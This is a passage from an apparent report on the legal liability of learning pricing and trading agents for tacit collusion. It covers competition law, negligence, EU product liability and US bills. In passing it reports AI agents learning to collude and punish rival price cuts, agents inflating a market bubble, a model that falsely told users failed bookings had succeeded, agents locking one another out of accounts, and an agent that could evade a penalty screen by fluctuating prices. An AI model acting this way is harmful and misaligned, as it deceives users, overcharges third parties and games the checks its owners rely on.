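| No outside competitors or powerful buyers to upset it | Assumed in most simulations |

The Commission's test for deterrence is less demanding than that of some of the economists. It does not have to prove a threat or an act of retaliation, and the prospect of a return to normal competition may be enough. Sellers whose agents never learned to undercut would probably still fall outside the definition. The Commission also expects that algorithms supplied by platforms or other third parties could help unequal firms to coordinate. In the simulations by Luo and colleagues, unequal costs undermined high prices, but those sellers had separate policies rather than a common supplier.

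Even after establishing collective dominance, the Commission would still have to prove abuse, because dominance itself is lawful. The guidelines deal with conduct that shuts out competitors, such as selling below cost to drive them away. Charging excessive prices is a different kind of abuse, called exploitative. The Commission says that its principles for finding dominance apply there too, but the guidelines give no test for when a price is excessive. Under a 1978 ruling about bananas, a price is excessive if it bears no reasonable relation to the product's economic value. Headphones priced at 1.776 sell for 78 percent above cost, but the firm could argue that even the competitive price would be 47 percent above cost.

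The European Commission acknowledges that authorities have rarely used Article 102 against tacit coordination, and its guidelines do not bind the courts. Using the article against tacit coordination between learning agents is a legal possibility that nobody has tested yet.

### Banning algorithms by their properties

The economist Joseph Harrington proposed a different rule in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018). He argues that the wrong in collusion is the reward-punishment scheme. The law targets agreements because authorities can't see a scheme in a manager's head but may find evidence of the conversations that set it up. With a pricing program, they can read the code or feed it made-up prices and watch how it responds, so the law could forbid the scheme directly, whether or not anyone agreed to it.

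Harrington does not offer a finished list of forbidden programs. He proposes to find one by research, in three steps:

1. Let learning programs compete in simulated markets until some end at high prices and others at competitive ones.
2. Compare the resulting policies, and look for properties that the high-priced ones have and the competitive ones lack.
3. Rerun the markets with those properties forbidden, and measure whether prices fall and whether the ban also damages useful features, such as quick responses to changes in demand.

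This would answer Turner's objection, because a court would not have to set prices or order anyone to price irrationally. It could let a shop charge 1.776 but forbid it to run software that punishes a rival for charging less.

One reply is that the threat is unproven. Ulrich Schwalbe, in *Algorithms, Machine Learning, and Collusion* (2018), concluded that collusion between algorithms was much harder to achieve than lawyers assumed and not a particularly relevant concern at the time. Fish and colleagues' fast language-model sellers have since weakened any argument based on difficulty alone. But no study has yet shown that algorithms in a real market independently learned to collude. This lack of evidence is a reason to hesitate over a ban that would bind every firm with pricing software, but a much weaker reason to oppose the research that Harrington wants first, which could be done in simulation.

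Critics also doubt that anyone could draw the line between competition and collusion. If a shop's software charges whatever its rival charged an hour ago, customers get every discount the rival offers, but discounting becomes pointless for the rival. The same code can be competitive in one market and punish price cuts in another. Learned policies are even harder to classify, since Q-learners often punish price rises as well as cuts, and Eschenbaum and Meylahn's maps of trained policies don't give a cutoff for collusion.

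A simpler rule, banning any software that reacts to rivals' prices, would be easy to state but might backfire. It would miss sellers like those in Hansen and colleagues' study, which never saw a rival's price, and in Wu and Zeevi's model it would forbid the use of information that lowers prices. A ban on retaliation would also miss the fixed mix of prices that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe. Harrington's third step is meant to catch such failures before a rule becomes law, but how well it does so depends on the markets in which researchers run it.

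Others think existing law is enough. Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting head of the Federal Trade Commission, suggested in 2017 replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If Bob may not collect confidential pricing plans from every firm in a market and then tell them all what to charge, software may not do it either. The Third Circuit quoted the test with approval when it allowed the Atlantic City case to proceed. The test works well for shared vendors, and the hotel and rent cases show that old statutes can apply to new software.

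The test has a different result when the learners are separate. If two Bobs replaced the two headphone sellers' agents, each would work for one shop, never speak to the other Bob, watch the price across the street and learn from experience that cutting his own price is unprofitable. American law has long allowed this, partly because courts had no workable way to stop it. Harrington's case for a new rule depends on whether software gives courts a workable way to do so.

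## Who is liable when no one intended the harm

The two headphone sellers would probably not be liable under competition law if their agents learned separately, even though their 1,000 potential customers lose $271 a round at a price of $1.776. Other branches of law can make someone pay for a harm without any agreement between competitors. Most require that a person did something wrong, but according to a well-known argument, there may be no such person when a learning machine causes the harm.

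### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person seems to meet the usual conditions of blame, because nobody intended or could predict the act. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gives the example of a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and missing the meeting costs a lot of money. The argument has four steps:

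1. A person is to blame for a harm only if that person had control over its cause and knew the relevant facts.
2. A machine that keeps learning in use follows rules that its programmer did not write. Neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
3. When such a machine causes harm through something it has learned, neither of them is therefore to blame.
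4. Society will not give these machines up, so such harms will keep happening, and it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for them.

The operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for what it does as long as it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. But no manual can describe what a lift will learn in a building it has never served. Similarly, the headphone seller chose profit as the goal and the software vendor wrote a correct learning rule, but neither chose the price of $1.776.

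The first step is too narrow if it requires control over the particular act. Someone who lets a badly trained dog loose in a playground does not control whom it bites but did decide to let it loose, just as someone decides to deploy a pricing agent. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without advertising the dangers, but adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell. That may be true for a 90-floor tower, where a fixed program could not keep up with changing traffic. But a headphone shop could use a fixed markup or have a manager set prices, so the fourth step is weak here as well.

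How much blame the decision deserves depends on what the seller could have known. Since Calvano and colleagues published their experiment in 2020, a vendor has been able to predict that two Q-learners may well settle above the competitive price, though nobody can predict the exact price. Matthias considers this kind of forecast and rejects it because a statistical fact is no guarantee against errors. That standard is stricter than the one courts use in negligence cases. They generally ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the type of harm, and do not require anyone to have foreseen exactly how it would come about.

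Published experiments make the harm foreseeable only for some software and only to some people. High prices mostly disappeared when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired trained sellers with others they had not trained with, and in simulations by Luo and colleagues, high prices did not last between firms with unequal costs. A vendor that sells the same learning program to every shop in a market can be expected to know this research and test its product, but a shop owner who installs the program from an online store probably can't.

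Owners also have more control over some agents than Matthias allows. He points out that people cannot supervise a machine that acts too fast or knows more than they do, and this applies to an agent that trades a thousand times a second. But the owner of an agent that prices headphones can check the price once a month, set a ceiling or switch the agent off. An owner has far more opportunity to step in when a high price lasts for months than when a lift makes one mistake.

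If a careful owner bought well-tested software, checked the prices and still could not have known they were too high, then perhaps nobody is to blame, and Matthias is right about this case. Somebody still has to bear the loss, though, and the paper explicitly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, which hides the difference. Another of its footnotes mentions that society spreads the cost of faultless accidents through taxes and insurance. Many countries already compensate workplace injuries without proof of fault. The case for payment is arguably stronger for the headphones than for the lift, because each seller gained $99 a round, while nobody profited from the lift's mistake.

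One proposal for closing the gap would make the program itself a legal person that can owe money. According to Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), the legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan objects that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to modern companies, have always acted through human officeholders who can be found, questioned and replaced under the law. A pricing agent may have no such officeholder. It also has no money of its own, so a judgment against it would be worthless to customers unless someone else had to fund it.

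### What a customer would have to prove

The legal routes differ in what the victim must prove and who pays.

| Route | What the victim must prove | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Intent-based rules | The purpose or state of mind that the rule names | The person or firm that had it |
| Negligence | A duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and a foreseeable loss of a kind that courts compensate | Whoever was careless: the vendor, the owner or both |
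| Employer's liability, by analogy | An act that would have been a legal wrong if an employee had done it on the job | The owner |
| Product liability | A defect that caused a type of damage the law covers | The manufacturer, which can include a software developer |
| Strict liability | That the activity or product caused the harm | Whoever the rule names, often the developer |

In every row, the victim also has to show a loss. The headphone customers would have to show what the competitive price would have been, which is hard without knowing the sellers' costs.

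### Intent and market manipulation

Rules against market manipulation may not cover harm that no one intended, because liability can depend on a state of mind. In the trading simulations described by Goldstein, agents inflated a price together and sold to investors following the trend. A human trader who did this deliberately in the United States could violate the Securities Exchange Act, which forbids raising a share's price through a series of trades in order to induce others to buy. A firm that told its agent only to trade profitably could truthfully say it had no such purpose.

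In cases about trading software, prosecutors have proved intent only where a person intended what the software did. In 2015 a Chicago jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia of spoofing, which is placing orders with the intent to cancel them. The programmer who wrote the software testified that Coscia had asked for something that would work like a decoy. If an agent had discovered the same tactic by trial and error, prosecutors would have had no such request to use as evidence of intent.

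Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, warn that if liability depends on intention, firms that use AI might be immune. They propose applying objective standards, which courts already use elsewhere. A court can hold someone to the conduct of a reasonable person regardless of what that person was thinking, or can treat a person as having intended the foreseeable results of an act. Ayres and Balkin stress that the people and companies that design and use the programs are the responsible actors, rather than the programs themselves. These people and companies should not owe less care because they replaced a human agent with software.

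The EU's Market Abuse Regulation already comes close to this approach. Its ban on market manipulation covers trades that push a price to an artificial level, or are likely to, and the regulator doesn't have to prove that the trader intended this. The firm whose agent created the bubble would have to show that it had legitimate reasons and followed accepted market practice.

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) instead proposes factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional under a particular legal rule. It draws on experiments in which agents kept pursuing a goal and formed their own strategies. These factors would suit the bubble-making agents, whose planning is part of the evidence, but they suit a Q-learner less well because its table contains estimates of profit and nothing that resembles a plan.

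Neither approach would help the headphone customers much, because the high prices were not a legal wrong. American tort law generally treats people as intending a result if they know it is substantially certain to follow, so an owner who notices the high prices and leaves the agent running does intend them. But a shopkeeper may lawfully charge $1.776 on purpose, so proving intent would not give the customers a claim. Ayres and Balkin's principle keeps owners from escaping a duty by using software, but a human manager would have had no duty to charge less.

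### Negligence in design, deployment and supervision

A negligence claim does not require intent. According to Lawfare, a developer is liable for negligence only if it failed to take reasonable care, and courts treat not following safety standards, industry customs or best practices as strong evidence of such a failure. The claim could be that the vendor designed a learning rule known to produce high prices, that the owner deployed it without asking for tests, or that the owner left it unsupervised.

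Some evidence supports the design claim. In Asker and colleagues' simulation, prices fell to the competitive level once agents also calculated what the prices they didn't choose would have earned. That calculation requires information about demand, but a vendor that had this information and didn't use it would need to justify its choice. An objective standard would also cover an owner who trains twenty agents in simulation, deploys the most profitable one and never looks at its prices, since a reasonable owner would have looked.

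But the headphone customers would probably lose before a court considered any of this. Courts in the United States and England seldom award negligence damages for purely financial loss when the parties have no special relationship. For example, a contractor who carelessly cuts a power cable usually owes nothing to a neighboring factory that loses only a day's profit. The customers also agreed to a price they could see, and a seller has no general duty of care to charge less.

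The result can be different when an agent misleads someone. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay a passenger about 650 Canadian dollars because its website chatbot had wrongly told him he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. The loss was purely financial, but the airline had a duty to its customer to take reasonable care that its information was accurate. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The same reasoning could help users misled by a model like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded.

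Even where the loss is of the right kind, a victim may be unable to show what the developer did wrong in training, because outsiders cannot see that process. Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction doctrine for negligence, similar to one in product liability. If a model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fell short of the safe performance people could expect, a jury could hear the case without further evidence of carelessness. The agents that locked one another out of accounts in Anthropic's experiment and those that emailed price floors to their rivals would be good candidates, but two programs that just keep prices high would not.

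### Treating the agent like an employee

An employer has to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. If this rule covered software, the victim would not have to find a careless person, and the owner, who collected the profit, would pay for the harm. But the rule applies only when the employee has committed a wrong, and a program has no legal duties to breach.

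O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, would solve this by giving AI agents legal duties but no rights, and by designing them to obey the law. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* compares this with a simpler approach, in which an agent counts as having broken the law if its action would have been illegal for a human. Under either approach, an agent could count as having violated the Sherman Act. The vending-machine agents that agreed on prices would have violated it, but the two headphone agents would not, because tacit collusion is lawful.

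Kolt (2026) applies the law and economics of principals and agents to AI. An employer traditionally controls an employee through pay, monitoring and the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit. Kolt argues that these methods may not work on AI agents, which make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. Kolt therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible and hold someone liable for what they do.

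The traditional theory is mostly about agents that neglect their principal's interests, such as an estate agent who sells a house too cheaply just to close the deal. The headphone seller's agent instead serves its owner well at the customers' expense. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) finds that computer science and law both recognize the problem of incomplete instructions, but that computer scientists have given too little thought to loyalty and to the third parties who deal with an agent. "Maximize profit" is an incomplete instruction, and even an employee who took it to mean lawful profit would not assume that it ruled out overcharging customers.

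Both the owner and the developer shape the agent. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarizes an article by Christina Lee, who calls developers "shadow principals" because they keep influencing an agent after someone else deploys it. Agency law has no category for them, so an approach based on employment would leave developers out, even though they may be the only party able to change what the agent learns.

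### Product liability in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and the directive applies to products that reach the market after that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). A victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true.

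The directive covers software and, according to DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* (2024), treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. In judging whether a product is defective, a court has to consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm, whereas Matthias argues that unpredictability removes responsibility.

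The directive does not help the headphone customers, because it does not cover purely financial loss. It compensates people for death and injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, and for damage to property or data that they do not use only for work. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people even if it is not at fault, but not for lost money. It contrasts this with the bank JPMorgan, which leaves losses caused by an AI agent with the client. Such a contract can settle who bears the client's own losses, but not what is owed to people who did not sign it.

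The same training method can therefore cause some harms that the directive covers and others that it does not. If a model trained on users' approval encouraged a user to take drugs and the user became ill, the directive could apply. If the model lied about a booking and the user had to buy a more expensive ticket, the directive would not apply, and the user would need to bring a claim in contract or negligence.

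A second European proposal might have helped people recover financial losses. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. It covered any type of damage for which national law allowed a fault-based claim. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Even if the directive had passed, the headphone customers would still have needed a national law that made the high price unlawful.

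European politicians have since reopened the question. In Jahangir's (2026) interview *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, European Parliament member Brando Benifei discussed the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for a new approach. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the parties supporting the Commission's president disagree about whether to bring such rules back.

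### Strict liability and the bills in Congress

Under strict liability, developers may have to pay for a harm even if they took every reasonable precaution. The usual objection is that this would discourage innovation. LawAI replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so a system that does more good than harm should still be worth building. This reasoning fits the headphone market, where the higher price costs customers more than the sellers gain. Sellers who had to repay the full loss would therefore be better off competing.

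Most proposals for strict liability concern much larger dangers. A model bill for American states by the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Developers could not argue in their defence that an AI model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. The bill would not cover small harms, such as a few cents added to the price of a pair of headphones.

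The SAFE AI Act goes further. Its discussion draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It comes closer than any other current proposal to addressing harmful strategies nobody asked for, because lack of intent would not affect liability. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) mentions civil penalties for violations. Such penalties normally go to the government, so whether victims can claim compensation depends on the liability provisions.

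The headphone customers would face two obstacles under such a law. The bill covers frontier models, so it would almost certainly exclude a small Q-learner, though it might not exclude an agent running on a leading language model. A court would then have to decide whether charging everyone a high price is an action "against" third parties, as deleting a competitor's files would be. If it is, the developer of the language model would have to pay for the overcharge, even though the shops kept the money.

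Other American bills differ mainly in what a victim would have to prove. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The AI LEAD Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would generally require someone who blames a defective design to show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced a foreseeable risk. A claimant could point to an alternative like the better learning rule in Asker and colleagues' simulation. Under the same bill, a company that only uses the system could ask a court to dismiss it from the case if the developer is available and solvent (National Law Review, 2025, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*), so the firm that made the profit might again pay nothing.

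The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would instead protect frontier developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published safety protocols and transparency reports. Ayres and Balkin's warning applies to this bill because a strategy that a model learned without anyone's knowledge is hard to call intentional or reckless.

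### How likely must payment be?

Suppose a legislature did make the headphone sellers liable. Each gains $99 a round from the higher price, because its profit rises from $223 to $322. If the sellers share their customers' loss equally, each owes about $136 for the same round. A seller that compares the two amounts will prefer to compete when

p × m × 136 ≥ 99

where p is the probability that it will have to pay and m is the multiple of the loss that a court awards. With ordinary damages, p has to be at least about 73 percent. With triple damages, which American law allows in private antitrust cases, 24 percent is enough.

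The $136 includes the losses of customers who bought nothing because of the price. These people have no receipt and could rarely claim. If each seller repays only the extra 30 cents on the headphones it sold, it owes $126, and the thresholds rise to 79 and 26 percent.

| What each seller repays | Amount per round | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all customers' losses | $136 | 73% |
| The overcharge on its own sales | $126 | 79% |
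| Three times half of all losses | $407 | 24% |
| Three times the overcharge | $377 | 26% |

Time limits on claims also raise the thresholds. If prices stay high for six years but customers can claim only for the last four, ordinary damages for half of all losses would not deter the sellers even if payment were certain. Triple damages would deter them only if the probability of payment were at least about 37 percent.

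Bryant and Eckard (1991) estimated that American price-fixing cartels had a 13 to 17 percent chance of being detected in any one year. At 15 percent a year, the chance over five years is about 56 percent, which is above the threshold for triple damages and below the one for ordinary damages. That figure is too high for learned collusion. The estimate comes from cartels that authorities caught, and two Q-learners don't leave behind emails or members who may confess in return for leniency, as human cartels do. Since p is the probability of paying, it also depends on the plaintiffs' chance of winning in court, which for the headphone customers is close to zero under the legal routes available now.

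The thresholds also depend on who pays. If each shop gave its software vendor a tenth of the extra profit, or about $10 a round, and the law made the vendor liable for the $136, a 7 percent chance of paying would be enough to deter the vendor. But the shop could promise to reimburse the vendor for any damages, which would return the threshold for the two together to 73 percent. A rule that makes developers liable would therefore deter more strongly if it limited such promises.

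### Getting the penalty into the policy

This arithmetic assumes that someone does the calculation. A person who runs a cartel can read about a fine in the newspaper and stop. A Q-learner updates its table using only the profit it receives after each round, which doesn't include a fine the owner pays from the company's bank account. If learning is switched off, nothing that happens to the owner can change the agent's prices.

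Entering the fine as a loss when it arrives would not work well either. Suppose the sellers have charged $1.776 for 10,000 rounds and a court orders each to pay for all of them at once. The payment is about 1,357 in the units of the agent's table, where each round's profit is 0.322. With a learning rate of 0.15, a single update cuts the entry for charging the current price in the current situation from 6.44 to about −197. The other 3,374 entries stay the same. The agent will stop charging that price in that situation, but it may move to the next price up as readily as the next one down, because it has learned only that one round brought a very large loss.

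Lawsuits take years, and the agent also cannot connect such a late penalty with the prices that caused it. With a discount factor of 0.95, a loss that arrives 100 rounds later counts for only 0.6 percent of its size, and 100 rounds is about four days if the shop reprices every hour.

To influence what the agent learns, the owner has to deduct the expected penalty from the agent's profit in the same round that the agent charges the high price. If the owner expects a 50 percent chance of triple damages, the deduction is about 0.204 a round, and the profit at $1.776 falls from 0.322 to 0.118, well below the 0.223 the agent would earn at the competitive price, where nothing is deducted. Such a deduction brought the prices of Garra's language-model sellers close to competitive levels.

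A poor formula for the deduction can create a new problem. For example, if the deduction applies only when a screen detects stable prices, an agent might learn to avoid it by charging high prices that fluctuate.

An owner can also change the software, which is simpler. It could buy an agent that estimates what other prices would have earned, or have the vendor test the program against unfamiliar rivals and retrain it if prices stay high. Whether owners do this will depend on how the law treats ignorance. If only those who knew about the high prices are liable, an owner is safest never checking what the agent has learned. Under an objective standard, failing to check would count against the owner.
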